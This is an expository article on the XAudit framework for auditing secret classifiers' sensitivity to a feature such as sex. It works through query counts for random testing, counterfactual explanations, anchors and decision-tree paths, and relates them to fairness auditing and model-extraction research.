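# XAudit: how explanations change the number of queries needed to audit a classifier

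## What the paper means by an audit and by a sensitive feature

An audit of a machine-learning model checks whether the model meets some norm, such as that a lender must not let an applicant's sex change the decision on a loan. Suppose a lender uses a classifier, a program that labels each application "approve" or "refuse", and keeps the program secret. An outside auditor suspects that the entry for sex changes some of the decisions. The auditor cannot read the program, so it has to send in applications, real or invented, and study the labels that come back. Yadav (2025), in *The Mainstays of Trustworthy Machine Learning*, calls this third-party auditing and describes it as a popular method for models that companies keep confidential for legal reasons or to protect intellectual property.

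The lender could send back an explanation along with the label. In this field, an explanation is extra information about why one particular input received its label. For a refused applicant, it might be the smallest change to the application that would have led to approval. By 2022, many researchers had proposed using explanations to help with auditing, but it remained unclear exactly how an auditor should use them and how much work they would save. In *A Learning-Theoretic Framework for Certified Auditing with Explanations*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) measured the work by an audit's query complexity, which is the number of inputs the auditor must submit before it can decide.

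Chhavi Yadav and Kamalika Chaudhuri, of UC San Diego, and Michal Moshkovitz, of Tel Aviv University, first posted the paper on 9 June 2022 and revised it that November. An early version covered linear classifiers and a class of models called extended thresholds. The revision of 5 June 2023, which they renamed *XAudit*, covers decision trees instead of extended thresholds. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published the final version in 2024.

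### The protocol and its premises

An audit involves a model owner (the paper's "data scientist"), who holds the hidden model and can inspect all of it, and an auditor, who can only send queries. In each round, the auditor picks an input and sends it to the model owner, who returns the label and an explanation. The auditor then either stops and gives a verdict or chooses another input based on all the answers so far. The verdict is Yes if the model has the property under audit and No if it lacks it. Yes usually indicates a problem, such as sex affecting decisions in the lender's case.

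Yadav and colleagues build their guarantees on these premises:

- Both parties know the hypothesis class, the family of models to which the hidden one belongs. The auditor might know, say, that the lender uses a linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cut-off, without knowing the weights.
- The parties agree on one explanation method before the first query.
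- The model owner answers truthfully. An owner who took every answer from some other model would escape detection.
- The auditor may submit any input it likes, including applications that no real person would make.

They also assume that the auditor can compute, for any model it can write down, how strongly that model has the property. This assumption is fairly mild. Assuming that the auditor knows the hypothesis class is much stronger, because that knowledge lets the auditor use an answer about one applicant to learn about others. A few labels reveal a good deal about the rest if the lender's model is known to be linear, but very little if the model could be almost anything. *Fairness Auditing* (2026) cites an impossibility result for black-box fairness audits, which shows that no strategy beats uniform random sampling once the hypothesis class is expressive enough. The result does not concern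 feature sensitivity or explanations, but the same difficulty presumably applies to auditing a large neural network by its labels alone.

### Responsive pairs and the score

The feature under suspicion is the feature of interest. Two inputs form a pair if they agree on every other feature and differ on this one. A pair is responsive under a model *h* if *h* gives its two members different labels, and the feature is sensitive for *h* if at least one responsive pair exists. The score is then

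s(h) = the probability that a pair, drawn at random from the set of all pairs, is responsive under h.

For example, a lender's application form might have three entries: sex, income in ten bands, and length of employment in ten bands. Each of the 100 combinations of income and employment gives one pair of applicants who differ only in sex. If the lender approves men from the fourth income band upwards and women from the fifth, sex changes the decision only in the fourth band. That band contains ten of the 100 pairs, so the score is 0.1.

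The draw gives every pair the same weight, however common or rare such applicants are. If 30% of the lender's real customers have incomes in the fourth band, sex determines the outcome for that 30%, but the score is still 0.1. A low score therefore doesn't guarantee that sex affects few real applicants, and a high score may come mostly from combinations that nobody submits.

Yadav and colleagues are concerned with more than discrimination. In one of their examples, an auditor suspects that pen markings on X-ray images influence a model's detection of lung cancer. In another, a loan model uses the applicant's zip code, which can stand in for race even when the data don't include race.

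### What a successful audit guarantees

An (ε, δ)-auditor must meet two conditions for every model in the class. It must answer Yes with probability at least 1 − δ when the score exceeds ε, and it must always answer No when the score is zero. Yadav and colleagues call the first condition soundness and the second completeness.

A Yes proves that the score is above zero, because the auditor never answers Yes when the score is zero. A No is less conclusive, since the score may be zero or anything up to ε. The auditor can also wrongly answer No when the score is above ε, with probability at most δ. For scores between zero and ε, the definition allows either answer, because in general no finite number of queries can guarantee finding arbitrarily rare responsive pairs. The choice of ε therefore determines how much sensitivity may go unnoticed. For example, a lender whose model treats men and women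 differently in one pair out of a thousand can pass an audit with ε = 0.01, and the auditor will have done its job correctly.

### Which properties an auditor can test

The June 2023 preprint defines a property as testable if two models that give the same label to every input always have the same score. Some properties are not testable, and no number of queries is enough to audit them, because two models could answer every possible query identically and still deserve different verdicts.

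Feature sensitivity passes, as Theorem 3.1 of that preprint proves. If two models agree on every input, they agree on both members of every pair. A pair is therefore responsive under one model exactly when it is responsive under the other, so the two scores are equal. The proof works only if the auditor can invent inputs. An auditor limited to the files of past applicants would often have only one member of a pair, and two models might agree on all those files but treat the missing counterparts differently.

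Data deletion cannot be audited from a classifier's answers alone. Suppose a customer asks the lender to remove her record from the model's training data. If her record made no difference to the result, retraining without it could produce exactly the same classifier. The answers would then be identical whether or not the lender honoured the request. Deletion is a property of the training process, as is the privacy protection that some training methods offer, so Yadav and colleagues leave both outside their framework.

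### Sensitivity and demographic parity

Fairness audits often check instead whether two groups receive favourable decisions at equal rates, a property called demographic parity. The usual measure is the approval rate in one group minus the rate in the other. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022), which was concurrent with the first version of *XAudit*, studied how to estimate that gap with few queries. Its setting also has a lending company, a secret model and a known hypothesis class, but the auditor receives labels without explanations and must return a number within ε of the true gap. The measure remains standard; *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) defines the gap in the same way.

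A classifier can have zero sensitivity to a feature and still approve groups at very different rates. Suppose a lender decides solely on whether an applicant has five unbroken years of employment. Changing the entry for sex on an application never changes the decision, so sensitivity to sex is zero and a correct auditor must answer No. But if 70% of male applicants and 50% of female applicants have the five years, their approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. The women's rate is about 71% of the men's, which would fall short of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule". Yan and Zhang mention this benchmark, under which every group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest.

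An auditor who suspects that employment history is a proxy for sex can make it the feature of interest, as in the zip code example. The audit will return Yes, but this shows only that employment history affects loans, which the lender would probably admit without an audit. It doesn't show whether employment history acts as a proxy for sex.

The opposite can also happen. A lender might require a higher income from women than from men, but have female applicants who earn more, so that 60% of each group qualify. Demographic parity then holds, but a woman whose income falls between the two cut-offs would have received the loan if she were a man, so the sensitivity score for sex is above zero. A sensitivity audit tests whether a classifier uses a feature directly, while a parity audit compares results across groups, so neither can replace the other. A regulator whose legal standard concerns unequal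 outcomes would learn little from a sensitivity score of zero.

### Random testing

The simplest sensitivity audit needs no explanations and no knowledge of the hypothesis class. The auditor draws pairs at random and queries both members of each. If any pair is responsive, the auditor answers Yes and can produce the two applications as evidence. If the auditor finds none after *m* pairs, it answers No.

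If the score exceeds ε, each random pair fails to be responsive with probability below 1 − ε, so all *m* independent pairs fail with probability below (1 − ε)^m. The auditor needs *m* to be large enough that (1 − ε)^m is at most δ. Yadav and colleagues give the slightly more conservative condition m ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ). With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the exact calculation requires 0.99^m ≤ 0.05, which first holds at *m* = 299, while their formula gives 300. Each pair takes two queries, so an audit with 299 pairs needs 598.

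That figure is the same for a linear model with five features and for a neural network with billions of parameters. Raising confidence by lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 increases the number of pairs only from 299 to 459. Detecting finer effects adds far more, since lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.001 with δ at 0.05 increases the number to 2,995. Estimating demographic parity by naive sampling also takes more queries, on the order of 1/ε² according to Yan and Zhang, or 10,000 at ε = 0.01 before constants. It takes more because an estimate of an approval rate has to average out sampling error, while a single responsive pair is enough to show sensitivity.

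A more sophisticated auditor is worth using only if it needs fewer queries than this baseline. An auditor with automated access to the model can easily make six hundred queries. Savings from explanations would matter when the model's owner charges for each answer or limits the number of queries, or when ε has to be very small.

### The general auditor

Random testing doesn't use what the auditor knows about the hypothesis class. Yadav and colleagues also describe a general auditor that uses all of this knowledge, for classes with finitely many models. The auditor keeps a search space, the set of models consistent with every label and explanation received so far, which starts as the whole class. Before each query, it calculates how many models would remain for each possible input and answer, then submits the input whose worst-case answer leaves the fewest models. It stops and returns Yes when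 every remaining model's score is above ε, or No when every remaining model's score is at most ε.

A class of four models is enough to show the method. Applications contain only income (high or low) and sex, so there are two pairs. The model returns labels without explanations, and ε is 0.01.

| Model | High income, woman | High income, man | Low income, woman | Low income, man | Score for sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
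| A: approve high incomes | approve | approve | refuse | refuse | 0 |
| B: approve men with high incomes | refuse | approve | refuse | refuse | 0.5 |
| C: approve everyone | approve | approve | approve | approve | 0 |
| D: approve men | refuse | approve | refuse | approve | 1 |

A query about a man with a high income is useless, because all four models approve him. A query about a woman with a low income might rule out only one model. A query about a woman with a high income always rules out two, which is enough to finish the audit. If the owner reports an approval, A and C remain, both have a score of zero, and the auditor answers No. If the owner reports a refusal, B and D remain and the auditor answers Yes.

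Querying the man with a low income also splits the class in half, but it is a worse choice. A refusal leaves A and B, which call for opposite verdicts, so the auditor needs another query. The rule rates the two queries equally because it is based only on the number of surviving models, not on what they imply for the verdict. Yan and Zhang's optimal deterministic algorithm does take the verdict into account. They treat the audit as a game against an adversary who may give any answers that fit some model in the class. The number of queries still needed is zero once the remaining models agree on the property to within 2ε, and otherwise one plus the number needed after the best query and the worst answer to it. No deterministic method has a better worst case, but the recursion is intractable for all but small classes, so Yan and Zhang add a randomized algorithm that needs somewhat more queries.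 The general auditor of Yadav and colleagues is also inefficient to compute, so it mainly serves to prove that an audit is possible.

Theorem 4.1 of the June 2023 preprint states that the general auditor is an (ε, δ)-auditor for any finite class. Truthful answers never eliminate the hidden model, so a verdict that fits every surviving model also fits the hidden one. The process ends because of testability. If two surviving models require different verdicts, their scores differ, so they must disagree on some input, and a query there removes at least one of them. A class of a million models would take about 20 queries if each query halved the number of surviving models, but such queries may not exist.

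Yan and Zhang also pointed out that the company may change its model after the audit while staying consistent with the answers it gave. They call an audit manipulation-proof if its estimate remains accurate to within ε for every model the company could switch to in this way. Random sampling can fail this test badly. For example, if a group consists of 2n equally common kinds of applicant, the class allows any labelling of them, and the auditor has seen n, the company can relabel the other n and move the gap by up to 0.5. Yadav and colleagues state that their general auditor is not manipulation-proof. In the table, the audit doesn't protect the size of the score, since the lender could move from B to D after a refusal and double its score from 0.5 to 1. The verdict of Yes would still be correct, because the auditor stopped only when all the surviving models agreed on it.

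### Auditing without learning the whole model

The general auditor closely resembles active learning, in which a learner tries to identify a classifier by choosing which examples to have labeled. In the variant with membership queries, the learner may make up examples, as the auditor does. Theorem 4.2 of the June 2023 preprint states that if a learner can identify the hidden model exactly in *T* queries, an auditor can reach its verdict in *T* queries by running the learner and then computing the score of the model it finds. The number of queries such a learner needs is therefore an upper bound on the number needed for an audit.

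An audit can take fewer queries than this upper limit. In the four-model class, if the lender approves the woman with a high income, only A and C remain, and the auditor can answer No without knowing whether income matters to the lender. Identifying the model would take a second query. It is harder to say how often an audit needs fewer queries than identifying the model. Yan and Zhang point to 2021 work by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues on a neighbouring task, checking that a model's accuracy is close to the best in its class. That task needs less data than learning for some hypothesis classes and just as much for others. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes fairness audits in which each query contains one person from every protected group and the auditor never sees the model's prediction for any one of them. This design is partly meant to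 make the model harder to extract.

A linear classifier is sensitive to a feature when that feature's weight is not zero. The auditor therefore doesn't need to learn the cut-off or the exact size of any weight, which saves many queries. A single query is enough if the answer includes a counterfactual explanation, which is the closest input that receives the other label.

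## Counterfactual explanations: one query for a linear classifier

A linear classifier is h(x) = sign(w·x + b), where x is the list of an input's feature values, w is the list of weights, w·x is the sum of each feature value times its weight, and b is a constant that sets the cut-off. The lender approves an application when w·x + b is zero or more. The inputs for which w·x + b is exactly zero form the decision boundary, which is a line for two features and a plane for three.

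The audit needs to determine only whether the classifier's weight on sex is zero. If it isn't, some application is close enough to the boundary that changing the applicant's sex would change the classifier's decision.

### Why one answer is enough

To find the counterfactual x' closest to a query x, Yadav and colleagues use ordinary straight-line distance, also called L2 distance. The shortest route from a point to a flat surface meets the surface at a right angle. The direction at right angles to the boundary is w itself, because moving along the boundary leaves w·x unchanged. The nearest boundary point is therefore x − λw for some number λ, and requiring the total there to be zero gives

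λ = (w·x + b) / ‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The counterfactual lies on the same line, at most a hair beyond the boundary. So x − x' = c·w for some non-zero number c, and each entry of the difference is that feature's weight times c. The entry for sex is zero exactly when the weight on sex is zero.

The auditor submits any application, subtracts the counterfactual from it and checks the entry for sex. It answers No if the entry is zero and Yes otherwise. By Theorem 3.2 of the June 2023 preprint, this is an (ε, 0)-auditor for every ε between 0 and 1, and it needs only one query. The auditor never errs, whereas random testing at ε = 0.01 needed 598 queries and could still miss a sensitive model 5% of the time. Learning a linear classifier with *p* features from labels alone takes on the order of p log(1/ε) queries.

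Suppose the features are income, debt and sex, with 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. The auditor submits x = (6, 2, 1), and b is 0. If the hidden weights are (3, −4, 0), the total is 18 − 8 = 10 and ‖w‖² is 25, so λ is 0.4. The counterfactual is about (4.8, 3.6, 1). Income is lower and debt is higher, but sex is unchanged, so the auditor answers No.

If the weights are (3, −4, 0.5), the total is 10.5, ‖w‖² is 25.25 and λ is about 0.416. The counterfactual is about (4.75, 3.66, 0.79), so the auditor answers Yes. That answer is correct, even though no applicant has a sex of 0.79, because the model can treat a man and a woman with the same finances differently. With an income of 6 and a debt of 4.6, it approves a man, whose total is 0.1, and refuses a woman, whose total is −0.4.

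The theorem has a small gap because the published algorithm doesn't handle a classifier whose weights are all zero. Such a classifier gives everyone the same label, so no counterfactual exists and the right verdict is No.

### The choice of distance

The argument depends on L2 distance. Many explanation methods instead use L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes, because it tends to produce advice that involves few features. Under L1, the smallest change that shifts a linear total by a given amount is a change to only the feature whose weight is largest in absolute value. For the weights (3, −4, 0.5), that feature is debt, which has to rise by 10.5/4 = 2.625. The counterfactual is (6, 4.625, 1). Sex is unchanged, so the same rule gives the wrong answer, No.

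L∞ distance, the size of the largest single change, can cause the opposite mistake. With the weights (3, −4, 0), the boundary is 10/7 (about 1.43) away. Income and debt must each change by that amount, but sex can also change by up to that amount without adding to the distance. The lender could truthfully return a counterfactual with a different sex, and the auditor would wrongly answer Yes.

Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) worked out how many exact counterfactuals reveal the entire boundary of a linear model in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*. One is enough when the distance is differentiable, as L2 is, because the points within a given L2 distance of the query form a round ball, and only one plane can touch the ball at a given point. The corresponding shapes for L1 and L∞ have corners, and planes with many different slopes can touch the same corner. For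 such distances, their method uses *p* + 1 counterfactual queries, where *p* is the number of features, or four for the lender's three features. This is an upper bound, and two queries are enough in their two-feature example.

They also studied robust counterfactuals, which lie far enough past the boundary that small changes won't undo the new label. Recovering the model then takes one robust counterfactual and one label under a differentiable distance, or *p* + 1 of each otherwise. The labels require no extra queries in the protocol of Yadav and colleagues, where every explanation comes with one. Under L2, a robust counterfactual still lies in the direction of w, so the check for a zero entry still works.

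Under any of these distances, an auditor who wants only the verdict can get it with two queries. Otto and colleagues give a formula in which the distance from an input to the boundary is the absolute value of its total divided by a number that depends only on the weights. The auditor submits the same application twice, once as a man and once as a woman. If the labels differ, the classifier is sensitive to sex. If they match, the two distances are equal exactly when the weight on sex is zero. Under L1 with weights (3, −4, 0.5), the man's debt has to rise by 2.625 and the woman's by 2.5, so the auditor correctly answers Yes.

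### Inputs that cannot take every value

Theorem 3.2 also assumes that any list of real numbers is a possible input. Suppose incomes run only from 5 to 10 and debts from 0 to 3. With the weights (3, −4, 0.5), the lowest possible total is 15 − 12 = 3, so the lender approves everyone and sex never affects the decision. A counterfactual computed over all real numbers would still change the entry for sex, and the auditor would answer Yes.

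A non-zero weight can be harmless even if the lender refuses some people. If applications record income and debt in whole thousands, 3 × income − 4 × debt is a whole number. Adding 0.5 never raises a negative whole number to zero, so no man and woman with the same income and debt would get different decisions.

Limits on the entries can also hide a weight that matters. Suppose the weights are (3, −4, −0.5), which favour women, and the lender's software limits the entry for sex to between 0 and 1. For the man in the example, the unrestricted counterfactual would raise that entry to about 1.19. The software leaves it at 1, so the auditor wrongly answers No. If the auditor had submitted a woman's application with the same income and debt, the entry would have moved from 0 to about 0.2.

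Even when a non-zero weight changes decisions, it may change very few. The appendix to the preprint proves that on a bounded input space, with the other weights scaled to a fixed length, the score is at most a constant times the size of the weight on the feature of interest. (The printed constant has a gamma-function factor in the denominator that the derivation puts in the numerator, but with three features the factor equals 1, so the error doesn't affect the bound.) For the weights (3, −4, 0.5), the applicants for whom sex is decisive lie in a strip of width 0.5/5 = 0.1. If the combinations of income and debt filled a disc of radius 10, that strip would cover at most 0.64% of it. An auditor working to ε = 0.01 could then answer either way, but the counterfactual audit always returns Yes, so a regulator would also want to know the score before acting on the result.

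### Counterfactuals that are not the closest

A one-line formula gives the closest counterfactual for a linear model, but finding it is much harder for most other models. The review *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) reports that the computation is hard for ensembles, which combine several models, and for most single models, with decision trees and monotonic classifiers among the exceptions. Most of the results it surveys assume yes-or-no features. Many explanation tools use rules of thumb to find a point that is reasonably close.

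Such a point need not lie in the direction of w. With the weights (3, −4, 0), a search might return (4.7, 3.7, 0), which the model refuses. The change of sex did not contribute to the refusal, but the auditor would answer Yes. Rounding error alone could cause the same mistake. The auditor could ignore changes below some tolerance, but would then miss small weights.

Actionable counterfactuals, which suggest only changes that a person could make, work less well for this audit. The lender will hold sex fixed, so the entry never changes and the auditor always answers No. This kind of explanation leaves out the features an auditor is most likely to investigate, such as sex, race and age. If the counterfactuals are otherwise exact, the auditor can get around this by submitting the same application as both a man and a woman. With the weights (3, −4, 0.5) and L2 distance, the man's counterfactual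 is (4.74, 3.68, 1) and the woman's is (4.8, 3.6, 0). The incomes and debts would match if sex had no weight.

| Rule for choosing the counterfactual | Weights (3, −4, 0): correct verdict No | Weights (3, −4, 0.5): correct verdict Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Closest in L2 distance | (4.8, 3.6, 1): No | (4.75, 3.66, 0.79): Yes |
| Closest in L1 distance | (6, 4.5, 1): No | (6, 4.625, 1): No, wrong |
| Closest in L∞ distance | (4.57, 3.43, any value from −0.43 to 2.43): possibly Yes, wrong | (4.6, 3.4, −0.4): Yes |
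| Closest in L2 distance with sex fixed | (4.8, 3.6, 1): No | (4.74, 3.68, 1): No, wrong |

Some systems return the nearest person in the training data who got the other label. That person may differ from the applicant in sex whether or not the model uses sex, so the auditor learns very little from the example. Yadav and colleagues rule out this kind of counterfactual, partly because the nearest training example may be too far away to be a good one. They name auditing with approximate or incorrect explanations as a major direction for future research.

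### Curved boundaries and decision trees

A Yes answer is correct for any classifier, linear or not. Suppose the closest counterfactual under L2 differs from the query in sex. Changing only its sex back to the query's value gives a point closer to the query. That point must have the query's label, or it would have been the counterfactual itself. It and the counterfactual therefore differ only in sex but have different labels, which makes them a responsive pair. A No answer depends on linearity, because if the boundary is curved, sex may be irrelevant near one applicant and decisive for another.

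Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, extended the right-angle argument from flat boundaries to any differentiable one. The line from a query to its closest counterfactual meets the boundary at a right angle, so each answer reveals the plane that touches the boundary at that point. If the approved region is convex (has no dents) and its boundary is smooth enough, these planes enclose it more tightly as queries accumulate. After *n* random queries, the expected share of inputs on which the copy disagrees with the original shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(p−1)), where *p* is the number of features. Halving this error takes twice as many queries with three features, but about a thousand times as many with 21.

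Dissanayake and Dutta's result for ReLU networks, a common kind of neural network, relies on their boundaries consisting of flat pieces. They divide the input space into small cells and assume that the boundary is flat within each, so one counterfactual in a cell reveals the boundary there. After n queries, the probability of recovering every piece is at least 1 − k(1 − v)^n, where k is the number of cells that the boundary crosses and v is the share of the input space whose counterfactuals land on the hardest piece to hit. If k were 100 and v were 0.001, about 7,600 queries would guarantee at least a 95% chance. Dissanayake and Dutta have no exact way to calculate k or v for a real network, so an auditor couldn't use the formula to decide when to stop.

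XAudit also covers lenders that explain only refusals, which it describes as the more common practice. A single query still reveals a linear model if the lender refuses the application. An auditor who submits random applications might need several to get a refusal. If the lender refuses 10% of the input space, 29 random queries give a 95% chance of at least one refusal.

These guarantees don't cover decision trees because their boundaries consist of steps. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, gave the first method that uses counterfactuals to reconstruct a tree exactly. It queries the centre of the input space, splits the space at each value that the counterfactual changed, and repeats this in every part. A part that contains no counterfactual has a single label and needs no further splitting. The counterfactuals only have to be locally optimal, meaning that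 no small adjustment would bring them closer to the query while keeping the other label. However, the attacker must be able to specify the region to search for a counterfactual, which the protocol of Yadav and colleagues doesn't allow.

In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the product of (sᵢ + 1) over all features, where sᵢ is the number of different thresholds the tree applies to feature *i*. A tree with four thresholds on each of three features can divide the space into 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 blocks. Khouna and colleagues compare their method with an attacker who already knows the tree and only has to confirm it. For this tree, their method needs at most about ten times as many queries as that attacker, by their formula, and they prove that no method that repeatedly divides the space can guarantee a better ratio. In tests on trees trained on five datasets, their method needed orders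 of magnitude fewer queries than the earlier exact attack, which relies on knowing which leaf each input reaches. An auditor could answer Yes as soon as a counterfactual changed the feature of interest, but might have to reconstruct the whole tree to answer No.

### The audit also reveals the model

Yadav and colleagues describe their one-query audit as partial learning, because the auditor gets the weights only up to scale and doesn't need b. But the auditor can also find b from the counterfactual, which lies on the boundary or very close to it, by choosing b to make the total there zero. In the first example, x − x' is (1.2, −1.6, 0). With these as the weights, 1.2 × 4.8 − 1.6 × 3.6 is zero, so b is zero. The scale doesn't affect any decision, and the label on the query tells the auditor which side of the boundary means approval, so the auditor now has a working copy of the lender's model.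 Otto and colleagues and Dissanayake and Dutta prove the same result as a warning to companies about model theft.

An auditor with enough queries could recover a linear model's weights to any accuracy from labels alone, so counterfactuals cause less loss of secrecy than they seem to. They reduce the number of queries from perhaps hundreds to one. For more complex models, even inexact counterfactuals reveal a lot. Dissanayake and Dutta trained copies of neural networks on 200 queries about a set of credit applications. The copies agreed with the originals on 96% of test cases when each counterfactual was the closest in L2 or L1 distance, or was the nearest real case with a favourable outcome, and on 95% when some features were fixed. Such a copy would be useful to a competitor but couldn't settle a sensitivity audit, because the 4% or 5% of cases where it disagrees with the original could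 include every applicant for whom sex is decisive.

Otto and colleagues recommend distances such as L1 to companies that want to protect a linear model. The one-query audit does not work with these distances, but the two-query version does, and it reveals less about the model. In the example with weights (3, −4, 0.5), the auditor learns from the two L1 counterfactuals that debt has the largest weight and that the weight on sex is an eighth as large. The weight on income could still be anything from −4 to 4, with b adjusted to match.

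## Anchors and decision paths: worst cases and measured averages

A lender unwilling to return counterfactuals might agree to give anchor explanations instead. An anchor is a box around the queried application in which all or nearly all applications get the same label. For an approved applicant with an income of 8 and a debt of 1, it might be "income from 7 to 10, debt from 0 to 2, either sex". Unlike a counterfactual, an anchor doesn't show where the label changes.

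Precision and coverage describe the quality of an anchor, and both depend on a distribution D of applications, which the model owner uses to build the box. Precision is the probability that an application drawn from D has the same label as the queried one, given that it falls in the box. Coverage is the probability that an application drawn from D falls in the box. With weights (3, −4, 0.5) and b = 0, the lowest total in the example box is 21 − 8 = 13, so the lender approves everyone in it and the precision is 1. If D spreads incomes and debts evenly from 0 to 10, the coverage is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

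### Narrowing down the weights

Yadav and colleagues analyse anchors with perfect precision for linear classifiers with b = 0. An extra feature that always equals 1 can take the place of b. Since the scale of the weights doesn't matter, the auditor can treat w as having length 1. The candidates for w then form the surface of a sphere, and each label rules out the candidates on one side of a cut through the sphere. After several answers, the remaining candidates form a patch whose area is hard to compute when there are many features.

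The auditor gets around this with a method from Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2015), in *Efficient Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis*. It replaces the patch with the largest ellipsoid, or stretched ball, that fits all the labels and has its centre μ on the sphere. The next query x is at right angles to μ, so μ·x = 0. Either label then rules out half of the ellipsoid, because every candidate w on one side of the cut has a mirror image 2μ − w on the other. Many queries meet this condition, but some would only make the ellipsoid thinner without shortening it, so the method chooses the query that cuts across the longest directions.

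Yadav and colleagues add a step called anchor augmentation. The auditor samples points from each anchor, gives them the label of the queried application and treats them as if the lender had labelled them. These extra points can shrink the ellipsoid without using more queries. At the end, the auditor takes the centre of the ellipsoid as its estimate of w. It answers Yes if the absolute value of the estimated weight on sex is larger than a tolerance Δ, and No otherwise.

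### Truthful anchors that add nothing

Lemma 3 of the June 2023 preprint describes an anchor made up of all positive multiples of the query x. For any candidate w and any λ > 0, the total at λx is λ times the total at x, so the two have the same sign. Every candidate that fits the label on x therefore fits the whole anchor, and the auditor learns nothing from the anchor beyond that label. The definition requires an anchor to be a box, which such a ray usually is not, but a lender could get nearly the same effect with a box that barely extends beyond the queried application.

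Requiring a minimum coverage wouldn't always help. Suppose the auditor knows that the lender approves everyone above some secret income. If the auditor submits an income of 7 and gets an approval, the anchor "7 and above" might cover a third of all applicants, but the auditor could already infer it from the approval.

The worst-case guarantee for anchors is therefore no better than for labels alone. By Theorem 3.3, the auditor is an (ε, 0)-auditor with on the order of p log(2C/ε) queries, where *p* is the number of features and C is a constant from the preprint's appendix, which shows that the score is at most C times the size of the weight on the feature of interest. The proof sets Δ = ε/(2C) and runs the method until the estimate is within Δ of the true weights. If the weight on sex is zero, its estimate is at most Δ and the auditor answers No. If the score exceeds ε, the weight exceeds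 ε/C, which is 2Δ, so the estimate exceeds Δ and the auditor answers Yes.

The proof also assumes that a score of zero implies a weight of zero. This holds when b = 0 and the input space is a ball around the origin, because the boundary then passes through the ball's center. It fails for a lender that approves every permitted application. In that case this auditor can wrongly answer Yes, as the counterfactual audit can.

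The query count in Theorem 3.3 rests on experiments rather than a proof. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues ran their ellipsoid method with 25, 50 and 75 features and found that the error after *m* queries was roughly e^(−m/(2p)), but they did not prove this rate. Chen, Hassani and Karbasi describe the method as a heuristic in *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* and offer another algorithm with a proof. Their algorithm breaks the task into p − 1 two-dimensional problems, solves each by binary search on a circle and combines the results. If the labels contain no errors, it needs on the order of p log(1/Δ) queries, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. Using it in place of the ellipsoid method would give Theorem 3.3 a proven query count that is almost the same.

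### The constant C and the number of features

The printed formula for the constant C also wrongly puts the gamma function in the denominator instead of the numerator. The preprint derives C by fitting a box around the strip of applicants for whom sex is decisive, then dividing the box's volume by a ball's.

With five features, the printed C is about 0.41, but a thin strip through the centre of the ball fills a fraction of the ball's volume equal to about 0.85 times the strip's width. The true score can therefore be about twice the supposed maximum. With 20 features, the printed C is about 0.0000044. At ε = 0.01, this would make Δ greater than 1,000, although no weight can exceed 1, and the auditor would answer No to every model.

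Moving the gamma function to the numerator gives a valid bound, but one that grows extremely fast with *p*, because a box is a poor fit for a ball in many dimensions. Comparing the ball's largest cross-section with its volume gives a better constant:

C = Γ((p + 1)/2) / (√π · Γ(p/2)).

This is 0.85 for five features and grows roughly like √(p/(2π)). The query count depends on C only through its logarithm, so the theorem keeps its form.

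Even with this repair, learning the weights can take more queries than random testing, whose query count doesn't depend on the number of features. The table uses the better constant and the learning rate that Alabdulmohsin and colleagues observed. For 500 features, this extrapolates well beyond the sizes they tried. Random testing here has a 5% chance of missing a sensitive model.

| Method | Queries at ε = 0.01 | Queries at ε = 0.001 |
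|---|---|---|
| Learning the weights, 5 features | about 50 | about 75 |
| Learning the weights, 50 features | about 630 | about 860 |
| Learning the weights, 500 features | about 7,500 | about 9,800 |
| Random testing, any number of features | 598 | 5,990 |

Learning is clearly better for models with few features or for very small ε. But real datasets can easily reach 50 features, because a common way to prepare them, which Yadav and colleagues also use, makes each occupation or education category a separate feature.

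### Typical anchors

A lender that isn't trying to be unhelpful would probably return more informative boxes. To see how much these might reduce the number of queries, Yadav and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each of three public datasets. The classifiers predicted whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year (Adult Income), whether a patch of forest is of a particular type (Covertype), and whether a borrower defaults (Credit Default). They then ran the ellipsoid method with and without up to 30 extra points per query, taken from a box of fixed volume around the query. On Adult Income, the version with extra points reached a lower error with less than half as many queries. The number of queries also fell clearly on the other two datasets.

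The boxes did not come from an actual anchor method, and the way the experiment used them probably overstates how many queries anchors save. Once the estimate of w is good, each query lies close to the decision boundary, because the method chooses x so that μ·x = 0. A box around such a query will often contain both approvals and refusals. Yadav and colleagues sampled only points with the query's label, which an auditor couldn't do without already knowing the labels. A perfectly precise anchor would have to stay on one side of the boundary, and such boxes might save fewer queries.

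They also measured the error in the weights rather than the number of queries needed for a verdict. The two are closely linked for this auditor because it always learns the weights before deciding. But the verdict depends on only one weight, and a lower total error doesn't guarantee a better estimate of that weight.

### Following the paths of a decision tree

A decision tree runs each application through a sequence of tests, such as "is income below 5?", until it reaches a leaf that gives its label. The natural explanation is the decision path, the list of tests the application went through and their results. Each path defines a box, and every application in the box follows the same path and gets the same label. So the auditor can tell, without a query, whether a new application would follow a path it has already seen.

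Yadav and colleagues' auditor starts with a random application. If its path includes a test on sex, the auditor answers Yes. Otherwise, it picks a test from the path at random and changes the application to get the opposite result, perhaps by raising the income above 5. If the changed application would follow a known path, the auditor draws random applications until it finds one that wouldn't. It then submits the new application and repeats the process.

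Each query reveals a new path. A tree with V nodes, counting both tests and leaves, has (V + 1)/2 paths, so the auditor knows the entire tree after at most that many queries. This makes it an (ε, 0)-auditor that uses on the order of V queries (Theorem 3.4). Yadav and colleagues knew of no method for learning trees with continuous features from labels alone. For yes-or-no features, they cite a 1991 method by Kushilevitz and Mansour whose running time is polynomial in the number of features and in 2 to the power of the tree's depth.

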